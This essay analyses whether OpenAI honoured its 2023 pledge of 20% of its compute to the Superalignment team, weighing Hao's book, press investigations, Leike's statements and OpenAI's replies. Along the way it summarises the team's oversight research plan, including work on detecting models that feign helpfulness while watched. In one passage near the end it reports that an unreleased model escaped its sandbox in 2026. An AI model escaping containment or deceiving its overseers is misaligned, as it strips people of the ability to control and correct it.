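# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" and OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute for Superalignment

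## The 2023 pledge, the team and Hao's book

In July 2023 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, set up a research team called Superalignment to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then to the work. Ten months later the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. In May 2025 Karen Hao, a journalist who began covering the company in 2019, published *Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, a history that draws heavily on people who worked there. Whether OpenAI kept the pledge is a narrower question than the book's main ones, but Hao had sources inside the company during the relevant months.

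### Compute, and why a research team needs it

Compute means computing power, which developers need to train AI models, run them for users and study how they behave. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many small calculations at once. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of Hao's book for The Nation, traces OpenAI's demand for chips to its "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with more training data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Microsoft has supplied OpenAI's computing infrastructure for years. Deck writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at times telephoned his counterpart at Microsoft every day to plead, "I need more, I need more, I need more."

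When chips are this scarce, giving more to one team usually means taking some from another. In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao describes how the Chinese company Baidu raced to build its answer to ChatGPT. Employees who were applying AI to drug discovery had to suspend their research and give up their chips to the chatbot. Researchers who test ideas by training models can do little without chips, even if they keep their jobs.

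OpenAI allocates its chips through a compute budget that it reassesses every quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Researchers could also request extra GPU capacity, called "flex compute", between the quarterly rounds. Under such a system, a team's share can shrink from one quarter to the next as the company's priorities change. A four-year commitment would therefore be valuable to a research team, because part of the compute supply would no longer depend on the quarterly decision.

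### What Superalignment set out to do

Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The method works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike argued that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that the existing methods would then fail. They thought such "superintelligence" could arrive within the decade. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Leike, who had joined in 2021, was head of alignment. The two were to lead the new team together.

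They planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. They would then run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align more capable systems step by step.

The first such system would need aligning, and most of the announcement's technical detail concerns how to do that. To train models on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team planned to use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems ("scalable oversight"). It would also study how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. It would then use automated searches to check the resulting model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. All of this work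 involves training and running models, so the team needed compute as well as money for salaries.

Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. They said a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. The team included members of OpenAI's previous alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company. Its work was to add to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, which covered misuse, bias and disinformation, among other risks.

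### The two wordings of the pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the same announcement, in different words. In the summary at the top, it said that it was starting the new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In a later passage about the team, it said that "over the next four years" it would devote 20% of the compute "secured to date" to solving the problem of aligning superintelligence. In the next sentence, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" and added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

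In the summary, the compute is for "this effort", which a reader would naturally take to mean the new team's work. In the body, it is for solving a problem that other teams might work on too. The summary gives four years as the time allowed for solving the problem, but in the body they are also the period over which OpenAI would dedicate the compute.

Both versions include the words "secured to date", so the 20% applies only to compute OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. If the company's compute then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. Neither version gives a number of chips or a schedule, and what the 20% amounted to was later disputed.

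Some readers left out these details from the start. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter subscribers that OpenAI had launched a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". This wording is simpler than either of OpenAI's own sentences and implies more compute for the team.

### From the announcement to the deadline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment and makes the pledge |
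| November 2023 | The board fires Altman, who returns as chief executive within five days (the "board crisis") |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike announce their departures |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike posts a thread criticising OpenAI's priorities |
| Mid-May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team |
| 20 May 2025 | Penguin Press publishes *Empire of AI* |
| July 2027 | The pledge's four years end |

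Sutskever was on the board that fired Altman, and within days he apologised for his part in it. According to Fortune (2025), employees revolted en masse before Altman returned.

News reports differ by a day or two on when Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the original posts show why. Gizmodo (2024) reproduced Sutskever's farewell message, dated Tuesday 14 May. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman's chiefs follows Ilya*, wrote early the next morning that Leike had posted "I resigned" on Tuesday as well. Leike gave his reasons only on Friday 17 May, in a thread that CNN (2024) covered that day, so mistaking the thread for his resignation dates his exit three days too late.

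The end of the team is harder to date exactly. Salib (2024) wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* on 22 May that OpenAI had had such a team "until last week", which points to the week of the resignations. Fortune (2024) reported on 29 May that OpenAI disbanded the team after its key safety staff had left. By then, ten months of the four years had passed. As of December 2026, the pledge's period has about seven months left, but the team announced with it has not existed for two and a half years.

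### The book and its sources

Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT and worked for MIT Technology Review and the Wall Street Journal before writing the book. She wrote the first major profile of OpenAI, for Technology Review, and Deck reports that the company then refused to speak to her for three years. While she was working on the book, OpenAI's communications staff invited her to interview employees at its headquarters, then withdrew the invitation. Altman would not talk to her either.

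Hao had many other sources. In *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview with Hao, Hendrix (2025) cited her own count of 300 interviews with around 260 people. About 90 were current or former OpenAI staff and executives, and another 40 had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI. The host of Downstream, another interview programme, added that the 90 from OpenAI gave her 150 interviews, so half of her interviews were with insiders, some of whom spoke to her more than once. Hao also drew on company memos, emails and messages from OpenAI's internal Slack chat.

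With this many sources, one person with a grievance is unlikely to have distorted the account. But the totals don't show how many of the 90 worked on Superalignment or saw its compute budget, which matters most for a claim about the pledge. Hao could quote OpenAI's people and documents, but because the company refused to cooperate, its official position on the pledge has to come from elsewhere. She finished writing in January 2025, so the book can't cover anything OpenAI has done or disclosed since.

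Hao's account can be partly checked against *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, published on the same day. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, which covers both books, Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's account and often expands on it. But Hao and Hagey seem to have relied on many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be.

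Hao criticizes OpenAI but does not side with its safety researchers, so she had no evident reason to exaggerate their grievances. In the tenth chapter, *Gods and Demons*, she describes two camps: "Doomers", who fear that AI could wipe out humanity, and "Boomers", who want to build it as fast as possible. She finds both "preaching from the same bible", because both treat human-level AI as close to inevitable and claim the moral authority to control it. She also writes of the "cultlike fervor" of effective altruism, a movement for doing good by calculation that funded much early research on AI risk. By her account, many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents.

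Hao is independent of the safety team but critical of OpenAI. She argues that AI companies, with OpenAI foremost among them, resemble colonial empires, which seize other people's resources and labour and justify it with talk of progress. She may therefore be readier than most writers to believe that OpenAI broke a promise.

### Reception and the water error

Hao's *Empire of AI* sold well and won several prizes, including the National Book Critics Circle Award and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism, both listed on the book's website. Transformer's reviewer called the reporting "exemplary" but the arguments "scatter-shot and often flimsy". The reviewer objects that Hao dismisses human-level AI on the ground that nobody can define intelligence, and dismisses catastrophic risks as speculation. The reviewer also finds the economics one-sided and the comparisons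 with slavery distasteful. These complaints concern Hao's reasoning about AI in general, not her account of events inside OpenAI, which the reviewer relies on.

The book's best-known factual error is in the twelfth chapter, on the environment. Hao wrote that a proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, questioned the figure. Hao acknowledged the error on social media in November 2025, as Undark (2025) reported, and Hao (2025) published a full correction on 17 December. She had taken the town's water use from a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres, of 1,000 litres each, as litres. With the right units, the residents used about 5.1 billion litres in 2019 and the data centre could use up to 5.3 billion a year, a ratio of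 1.045.

Some disagreement remains. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the true ratio at about 0.22, which would make the original claim wrong by a factor of roughly 4,500. For her figure, Hao assumes that Google would draw the maximum the permit allowed, 169 litres a second. She defends this by arguing that any discount for a data centre still being planned would be guesswork. In the same post she corrected a sentence about AI's worldwide water demand, where she had written "consume" for water that data centres and power stations only "use", or withdraw.

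Hao's error in the water figure is only weak evidence about the reliability of her reporting from inside OpenAI. She made it by dividing two public figures, one of which had the wrong unit, and a careful reader could find it without contacts in Chile. Her account of the company relies on internal messages and what people told her, which can be distorted by faulty memory, resentment or a partial view of events. The water figure doesn't show how well she guarded against those problems. It is a reason for caution about her numbers, since Hao accepts that a simple sense check would have caught the mistake, and the pledge was a promise about a number. Her account of how much compute the team received is most reliable where another reporter has reached the same answer from other sources.

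## The case that OpenAI did not deliver the compute

Most of the case that OpenAI fell far short of the pledge comes from two magazine investigations, one in Fortune in May 2024 and one in the New Yorker in April 2026. Jan Leike's resignation posts support it. Hao's book mainly provides background on how scarce chips were inside the company and why a safety team would struggle to get them.

### Hao on the chip shortage

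According to a detailed chapter-by-chapter summary of Hao's book, the shortage became acute with the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's staff expected little from what they called a research preview, but demand overwhelmed the company's servers. Hao describes an engineer at a party who would not socialise because "all the GPUs are melting". OpenAI took compute from its research teams to cope. The shortage later delayed projects, and the company dropped some work on more efficient models because it could not spare the chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, moved GPUs from Microsoft's own teams to OpenAI, but that was still not enough.

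Chips were still short just before the pledge. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on a blog post by Raza Habib, who ran the London start-up Humanloop. Habib wrote that Altman had blamed a lack of GPUs for delays to OpenAI's short-term plans and for problems outside developers were having with its services. These remarks are second-hand, but they agree with Hao's account. If Habib reported them correctly, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to long-term research a month after its chief executive had complained of having too little for its existing plans. The promise would therefore be hard to keep, and OpenAI's leaders had reason to know that when they made it.

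In her tenth chapter, Hao also describes why safety teams tended to lose arguments at OpenAI. She writes that product staff could point to user growth, revenue and victories over competitors. Safety staff had fewer agreed measures of success, and often had to justify a delay by describing harms that had not happened yet, which colleagues could dismiss as speculation. Superalignment was in an even weaker position, since it studied how to control systems that did not exist.

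Hao's fifteenth chapter bears on the pledge less directly. It describes how Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, repeatedly planned around what OpenAI could deliver, then found that Altman had privately agreed to something larger or faster. Other people then had to keep the promise or explain why they couldn't. Hao's examples concern Microsoft, so they don't establish that the 20% pledge was another commitment of this kind. They also don't show who approved the pledge or whether anyone checked that OpenAI had enough compute to fulfill it.

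The summary contains no figure for Superalignment's share of compute in its accounts of the team's launch (chapter 13) and end (chapter 17). The book may still have one, since a summary can leave out numbers. The specific findings about the team's budget come from Fortune and the New Yorker, not from Hao.

### Fortune's investigation

Four days after Leike posted his thread, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) that OpenAI had never given the team the compute it promised. He had spoken to about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both.

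Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. OpenAI had pledged 20% of that same total, so later growth in its supply cannot explain the gap they described.

The team could get compute through its regular allocation in the quarterly budget or by requesting flex compute. By these accounts, the allocation was far below 20%, and executives routinely turned down the requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Murati was among the other executives involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

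Superalignment was asking for more compute than it had, and senior people were refusing, which rules out the innocent explanation that the team had no use for more. A new research group needs time to hire people and design experiments, and Superalignment was small, with about 25 people remaining when OpenAI disbanded it, so it might not have needed a fifth of the company's chips in its first year. Kahn's article does not give the size of the requests, however, and the team might still have ended up well under 20% if executives had approved every one of them.

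Kahn also gives no figure for the compute the team received. "Far less" than 20% could mean 10% or 1%, which makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI was slow to keep its promise or was ignoring it.

### Leike's resignation posts

Leike is the only person in Kahn's article who discusses the team's compute under his own name. He was unusually well placed to know about it because he led the team for its whole existence, and did so alone after Sutskever stopped work in November 2023. In his thread of 17 May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months, that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that the research was getting harder and harder to do.

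Leike wrote that his team was "sometimes" short of compute, and he was describing the previous few months rather than the whole period since July. In the posts that Fortune quoted, he did not mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. His posts confirm a shortage, which is a weaker claim than the one Kahn's anonymous sources made.

Compute was only one of his complaints. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He thought the company was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of human-level AI, and he called on its remaining employees to change its culture. A reader could discount what he said about compute because he was leaving after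 a long quarrel. But he also led a team, and he would have seen the company's priorities most directly in that team's budget.

### The New Yorker's figure

Two years later, the technology newsletter Tech Brew reported that, according to the New Yorker, the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, and on the oldest hardware. The figure comes from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow and Marantz discussed their work with a Lawfare editor that month in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

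Tech Brew's short account leaves open what the 1% to 2% is a percentage of. If the base is the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team had between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised level. If the base is everything OpenAI had at the time, the comparison depends on how fast the company's supply was growing:

| Growth in OpenAI's total compute since July 2023 | 1% of the new total, as a share of the July 2023 base | 2% of the new total, as a share of the July 2023 base |
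|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| Doubled | 2% | 4% |
| Five times as much | 5% | 10% |
| Ten times as much | 10% | 20% |

OpenAI's compute would have had to grow at least tenfold within the team's ten months for the team to have had a full 20% of the July 2023 base. That much growth seems inconsistent with the shortages Hao describes. However, the table is based on the assumption that the pledge meant a steady share from the beginning, and OpenAI never published a schedule.

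The reported use of old hardware could make the shortfall worse. Older GPUs do fewer calculations per second, so 1% to 2% of OpenAI's chips would supply less than 1% to 2% of its computing power if most of the others were newer. Older GPUs also tend to have less memory, which makes it harder to work with the largest models, the ones most relevant to the team's purpose. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of computing power rather than of chips, it already includes the difference in speed, and only the memory disadvantage remains.

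It is also unclear where the number came from. Tech Brew describes an investigation that drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who was a safety lead at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic. Amodei's notes can't be the source because they date from his time at OpenAI, which ended well before Superalignment existed. Sutskever's memos could be. Hao describes him giving dossiers on Altman to the board's independent directors before the board fired Altman in November 2023. If these are the same memos, they cover at most the team's first four and a half months, so a figure for its whole existence would have to come from somebody else.

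### What the team managed to publish

In December 2023, the Superalignment team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for a human and the stronger one for a future system that people could not fully check. This was one of the problems the team had set itself in July, about five months earlier.

So the team had enough compute to run experiments on language models and publish them. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. That is plausible, since the planned automated alignment researcher would need far more compute than a first round of experiments. The paper is also poor evidence about the months Leike complained of, because the team must have done most of the work before December, largely before the board crisis or shortly after it.

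### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulties in getting compute worsened after the board crisis. Another disputed this and said the team had faced these problems from the start.

The two versions differ less than they seem to. If access "worsened" in November, it was presumably already imperfect. All the sources agreed that the team had never been anywhere near 20%, including between July and November 2023, when Sutskever was still chief scientist, on the board and leading the team. The board crisis may explain why access got worse, but it can't explain why OpenAI had not provided the compute before then.

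The first months leave some room for doubt, because only one or two quarterly budget rounds can have fallen between the announcement and Altman's firing. In October 2023, a sympathetic observer could have thought that OpenAI was still working out how to fit a large new commitment into its budget, and that the team's share would rise. That was much harder to believe by May 2024, because the allocation had not climbed towards 20% and five people said that access had become more difficult.

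Kahn's sources said that getting compute became more difficult because the team had lost Sutskever. He had been the only member with enough influence in the company to win an argument about compute. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn that he had no access to it and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving, although some news reports said he led the team remotely after the crisis. Hao's account of the same months supports their explanation. She writes that the safety camp as a whole lost influence once Altman was back with a friendlier board, and that the employees most worried about catastrophe began to leave in larger numbers.

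Superalignment's shortage of compute may also have a more ordinary explanation than punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman. In early 2024, OpenAI was hurrying to finish GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, before a Google event, and its next large model, Orion, was running late. Both projects needed GPUs and may have competed with Superalignment for them just after the team had lost its best advocate. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

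### Whether OpenAI singled the team out

Other researchers at OpenAI were short of chips too. ChatGPT had already taken compute from research teams before Superalignment existed, and the shortage continued after the team ended. In 2026 The American Bazaar relayed a Financial Times report in which ten current and former employees said researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". They said executives increasingly refused requests from those working on anything other than large language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas properly.

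That report concerns a later period and different teams, but it makes it less likely that the refusals in 2023 and 2024 reflected a particular hostility to safety research. Showing that OpenAI treated Superalignment worse than its other research groups would require comparing how often each group's requests succeeded, and neither Kahn's article nor Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker article contains such a comparison.

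The comparison matters less to the pledge than it might seem, though, because OpenAI had promised the team a fixed fraction of its compute, not just the same treatment as other teams. A reserved share is useful only when chips are scarce, since a team with plenty of GPUs doesn't need one. A general shortage explains why OpenAI's executives would have found the pledge hard to keep, but if they responded by treating Superalignment like any other research team, they were setting the pledge aside.

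### How independent the accounts are

The number of publications supporting the case may overstate how well corroborated it is. Fortune and the New Yorker both reported a large shortfall, Leike complained publicly about compute, and The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* relayed a TechCrunch report that the promised resources never arrived. But few people were in a position to know the team's budget. The team had about 25 members at the end, and even counting some former members and a handful of executives, reporters looking for sources would soon have been calling the same people. The 90 or so OpenAI insiders whom Hao interviewed may well include some of them.

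In 2024 one of Kahn's sources, explaining how vague the pledge was, imagined a schedule under which the team would get "1% or 2%" in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure for what the team received is also 1% to 2%. This could easily be a coincidence, but Kahn's source may have chosen those numbers because they were close to the real ones, or may have later spoken to the New Yorker.

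Kahn's six sources are better evidence than one, but they are not independent, because people on the same team would have heard of the same refusals from the same vice president. Their agreement makes it unlikely that anyone invented or badly misremembered the refusals. It does less to rule out an error they all shared, which could have happened if OpenAI was counting compute used by other teams towards the 20% without telling them.

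The sources may also have shared a grievance. OpenAI had just closed their team or their colleagues' team, and both of its leaders had left. Two things make it less likely that they coordinated a story. They contradicted each other about when the trouble started, which they probably would have avoided if they had agreed on a version. They also had little to gain from speaking anonymously, and those with shares in OpenAI believed they could lose a great deal if the company identified them.

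There is therefore strong evidence that the team's own allocation fell short of the pledge, and of roughly how far it fell short. The evidence for the exact amount is weaker. The only figure is The New Yorker's range, and it is uncertain where that range came from and what total it was measured against. Kahn cites no budget document, and OpenAI's quarterly allocations for 2023 and 2024, which would settle how much compute the team received, are not public.

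## OpenAI's answer and the possible meanings of "20%"

OpenAI has never given its own figure for the compute the Superalignment team received. It argues that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company, and that one team's budget therefore can't show whether it kept its word. Its executives made this argument publicly at the end of July 2024, more than a year after the announcement and two months after the team disbanded. Leike had said something close to part of it in July 2023.

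### The replies of May 2024

Altman answered Leike's resignation thread with a short post agreeing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promising a longer reply. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted the longer reply, signed by both men, on Saturday 18 May.

In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman and Altman defended the company's record by pointing to their warnings about the risks of advanced AI and the work done to release GPT-4 safely. They also cited the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for managing severe risks from new models. They wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing next, and would accept later releases if a model was not yet safe enough. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. That is a fair account of the emphasis, though Altman and Brockman also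 listed scalable oversight, one of Superalignment's own research problems, among the hard problems still to solve.

They did not mention compute or the 20%, although Leike had complained about compute the day before. Three days later Kahn published an article explicitly charging that OpenAI had broken the pledge, and the company did not comment. If OpenAI already understood the 20% as covering many teams, it could have answered much of the article by saying so in one sentence. Its silence is only weak evidence that it did not understand the pledge that way, however, because it was also dealing that week with disputes over its exit agreements and over a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's.

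OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. This may have been a sensible way to organise alignment research, but it made the pledge harder to check, since there was no longer one team whose compute could be compared with the 20%.

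### The exchange with the senators

On 22 July, five members of the US Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. Citing both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article, they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

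Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI was still upholding the commitment. He wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to a specific team. Altman repeated the point the next day in a social media post, which NDTV reproduced.

| Statement | Share | Base | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
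| Senators, 22 July 2024 | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon, 31 July 2024 | At least 20% | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
| Altman, 1 August 2024 | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

The senators had already misstated the pledge in their question. They left out "secured to date", which made it sound larger, and they replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made it easier to meet. Kwon also described the purpose as AI safety. His words "had secured" partly preserved the original limit, but he did not tell the senators that they had misdescribed the pledge. NDTV then reported a promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Altman left out any mention of compute already secured, but presented his version as what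 the company had said the previous July.

The senators had asked for a percentage only if OpenAI's answer was no, so by answering yes, OpenAI also avoided that request. Kwon's passage on the pledge includes no amount of compute, no schedule and no list of the teams that were using the compute.

### What OpenAI has said in 2026

The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *OpenAI #16* that Altman replied to the New Yorker's article the week it came out. OpenAI still hasn't published its own figure for the team's share of compute, which the magazine reported as 1% to 2%.

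Brockman discussed compute for safety work in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He was talking about Astra, a new model and the first that OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. He said that part of that effort went into making the model more capable, "but so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He gave no figure for that compute, though he did say that OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned the pledge or Superalignment. His remark suggests that safety work now uses a lot of compute, but it doesn't show how much any team received in 2023 or 2024.

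### Leike's evidence for the wider reading

OpenAI's position has better support than its critics usually acknowledge, much of it from Leike. About two weeks after the announcement, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, and suggested that the new team might have more compute per person than any other. Leike said this was the wrong way to look at it, because the compute was "allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". He said his team might develop methods, and another team that was good at scaling might then use much of the compute.

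He drew the same distinction more briefly in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month, saying OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". Together with the 80,000 Hours interview and the announcement's line about many teams contributing, this shows that Leike, who co-wrote the pledge, did not regard the compute as his team's property. The remark alone would be weaker evidence, since he could have just been rephrasing. He also had good reason to prefer the narrower reading, which would have given him more control. Some critics wrote in 2024 that they had never heard the wider reading before Kwon's letter, but it had been public for a year.

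The interviews also support OpenAI's case on timing. Leike told both hosts that "secured to date" included purchase orders as well as compute OpenAI could already use, so some of the pledged compute may not have been available in the first months. He told AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, that the team still had to work out how to use the compute wisely, and that the team might need much less than 20% or a lot more. On his timetable, the team would find the right techniques in about two years and mostly finish its automated alignment researcher after three. The largest demand for compute would come after that, when OpenAI could run many copies of the automated researcher. Providing most of the compute near the end would fit this plan.

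But Leike also said the commitment was meant to assure the team that it would have the compute it was betting it could turn into progress on alignment. He was confident that with a good plan they could get even more. OpenAI's leaders could have kept to a slow schedule and still approved extra GPUs when the team asked. Whatever the pledge literally required in its first year, the refusals that Kahn's sources described are hard to reconcile with the assurance Leike thought he had.

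### Whether "safety" means "superintelligence alignment"

Leike's interviews support sharing the compute among teams, but not Kwon's other change to the pledge, which was to let the compute be used for any kind of safety work.

Leike told Filan that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two parts. One worked on "practical alignment", making the company's most capable current models behave well. After ChatGPT's success, this became a large project spread over other teams, involving probably more than a hundred people. The other part, which worked on problems that did not exist yet, became Superalignment. Leike told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and automatically monitoring for abuse belonged with the ChatGPT product. He thought this work was important but not his team's aim. The announcement had also separated such work from Superalignment.

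Kwon's wording could cover all of that existing work and much of the reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI would pay for anyway because it makes ChatGPT pleasant to use and therefore more valuable. A company could keep a promise of "safety" compute defined this broadly without giving anything extra to the problem named in the pledge.

Events in August 2026 show how much compute the wider category of "safety" can take up. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company said its new safety monitoring required about 20% extra compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the pledge, but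 if it means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total, or about 17%. OpenAI could then devote close to 20% of the compute in the monitored part of its work to "safety" without running any alignment experiments.

The boundary is not always clear. Leike described his team's central task as distinguishing a model that wants to help from one that only pretends to while people are looking. Monitoring a model that might try to escape is somewhat related to that task, and filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT is much less so. OpenAI hasn't said which projects it counts.

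Leike did tell Wiblin that the pledge should be compared with OpenAI's previous investment in alignment, and that the 20% was a lot more than a threefold increase. OpenAI could not have produced such an increase by merely counting safety work it was already doing.

### How other people understood the promise

Outsiders described the pledge differently from the first month. Shapira's July 2023 opinion piece, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, said that OpenAI would dedicate 20% of its compute resources to the team. The South China Morning Post said the compute was for solving the problem and mentioned the team separately. However, it described the total as compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which doesn't clearly separate what the company already had from what it would obtain later. Wiblin introduced the episode by saying that the compute would go to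 a project Leike would oversee, though his guest went on to correct him.

Critics of Kwon's letter argued that people inside OpenAI had also understood the compute to be for Superalignment. Kahn's sources judged the pledge by what the team received. One reader proposed a correction to Altman's August post through Community Notes, X's system for letting users add context to posts. In the note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), the reader objected that the original commitment was to the effort led by Sutskever and Leike, not to safety across the company.

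The critics overstate their case when they treat the announcement as an unambiguous promise to one team. Their complaint that OpenAI let the confusion continue is stronger. OpenAI could have corrected the record when the first commentary appeared, when Kahn asked for comment, and when the senators misdescribed what the 20% was a share of. Kahn's source said that even the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. Journalists may have been at fault for misunderstanding the pledge, but the team had to plan experiments with the compute and should have known how much to expect.

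### What different schedules would require

Kahn's source suggested 20% each year or 5% each year as alternatives to the schedule with most of the compute in the fourth year. The numbers below are illustrative because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Suppose the compute secured by July 2023 supplies 100 units a year for four years, and OpenAI spreads each year's allocation evenly over that year. The last column covers the ten months before the team ended.

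| Reading of the pledge | Units in years 1 to 4 | Four-year total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 supply every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 16.7 |
| 5% of the July 2023 supply every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Most of the compute in the last year | 1, 2, 2, 15 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 20% of a total supply that doubles every year | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 300 | 16.7 |

A team receiving 1% to 2% of the July 2023 supply would have had between 0.8 and 1.7 units by then. If the pledged compute was for the team, this would fall short of every schedule in the table except the one that leaves most of the compute until the last year, which 1% would exactly meet. The New Yorker's percentage may refer to a larger total, but that could make up the shortfall only on the 5% reading, and not easily, because even at 2%, OpenAI's total supply would have had to average two and a half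 times the July 2023 level over those ten months.

The two 20-unit readings are also somewhat strained. The July 2023 supply comes to 400 units over four years, and a fifth of that is 80. To get 20, OpenAI would have to take a fifth of one year's supply and spread it over four years. Nothing in the announcement rules this out, but few readers would have expected it of a company that was advertising how seriously it took the problem.

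Under the company-wide reading, other teams could use the compute too, but the total due was the same. On the 80-unit schedule, OpenAI owed superintelligence alignment 16.7 units by mid-May 2024. If Superalignment had at most 1.7 units, other teams must have used at least 15 for OpenAI to be on schedule, or about nine times as much as Superalignment. If it had only 0.8, they must have used about nineteen times as much. That seems unlikely so early, because Leike expected other teams to use large amounts once his own had found methods worth scaling up. It is much more plausible if OpenAI also counted work on the safety of its existing products.

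### A fixed base in a growing fleet

The pledge also takes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. If its total supply doubles every year from 100 units, it reaches 800 in the fourth year, and 20 units falls from 20% of the total to 2.5%. The 15 units in the last year of the delayed schedule would be less than 2%. On that schedule, OpenAI could be keeping its pledge in 2027 while giving 2% of its compute to superintelligence alignment, though a reader who learned that figure might think it had broken its promise.

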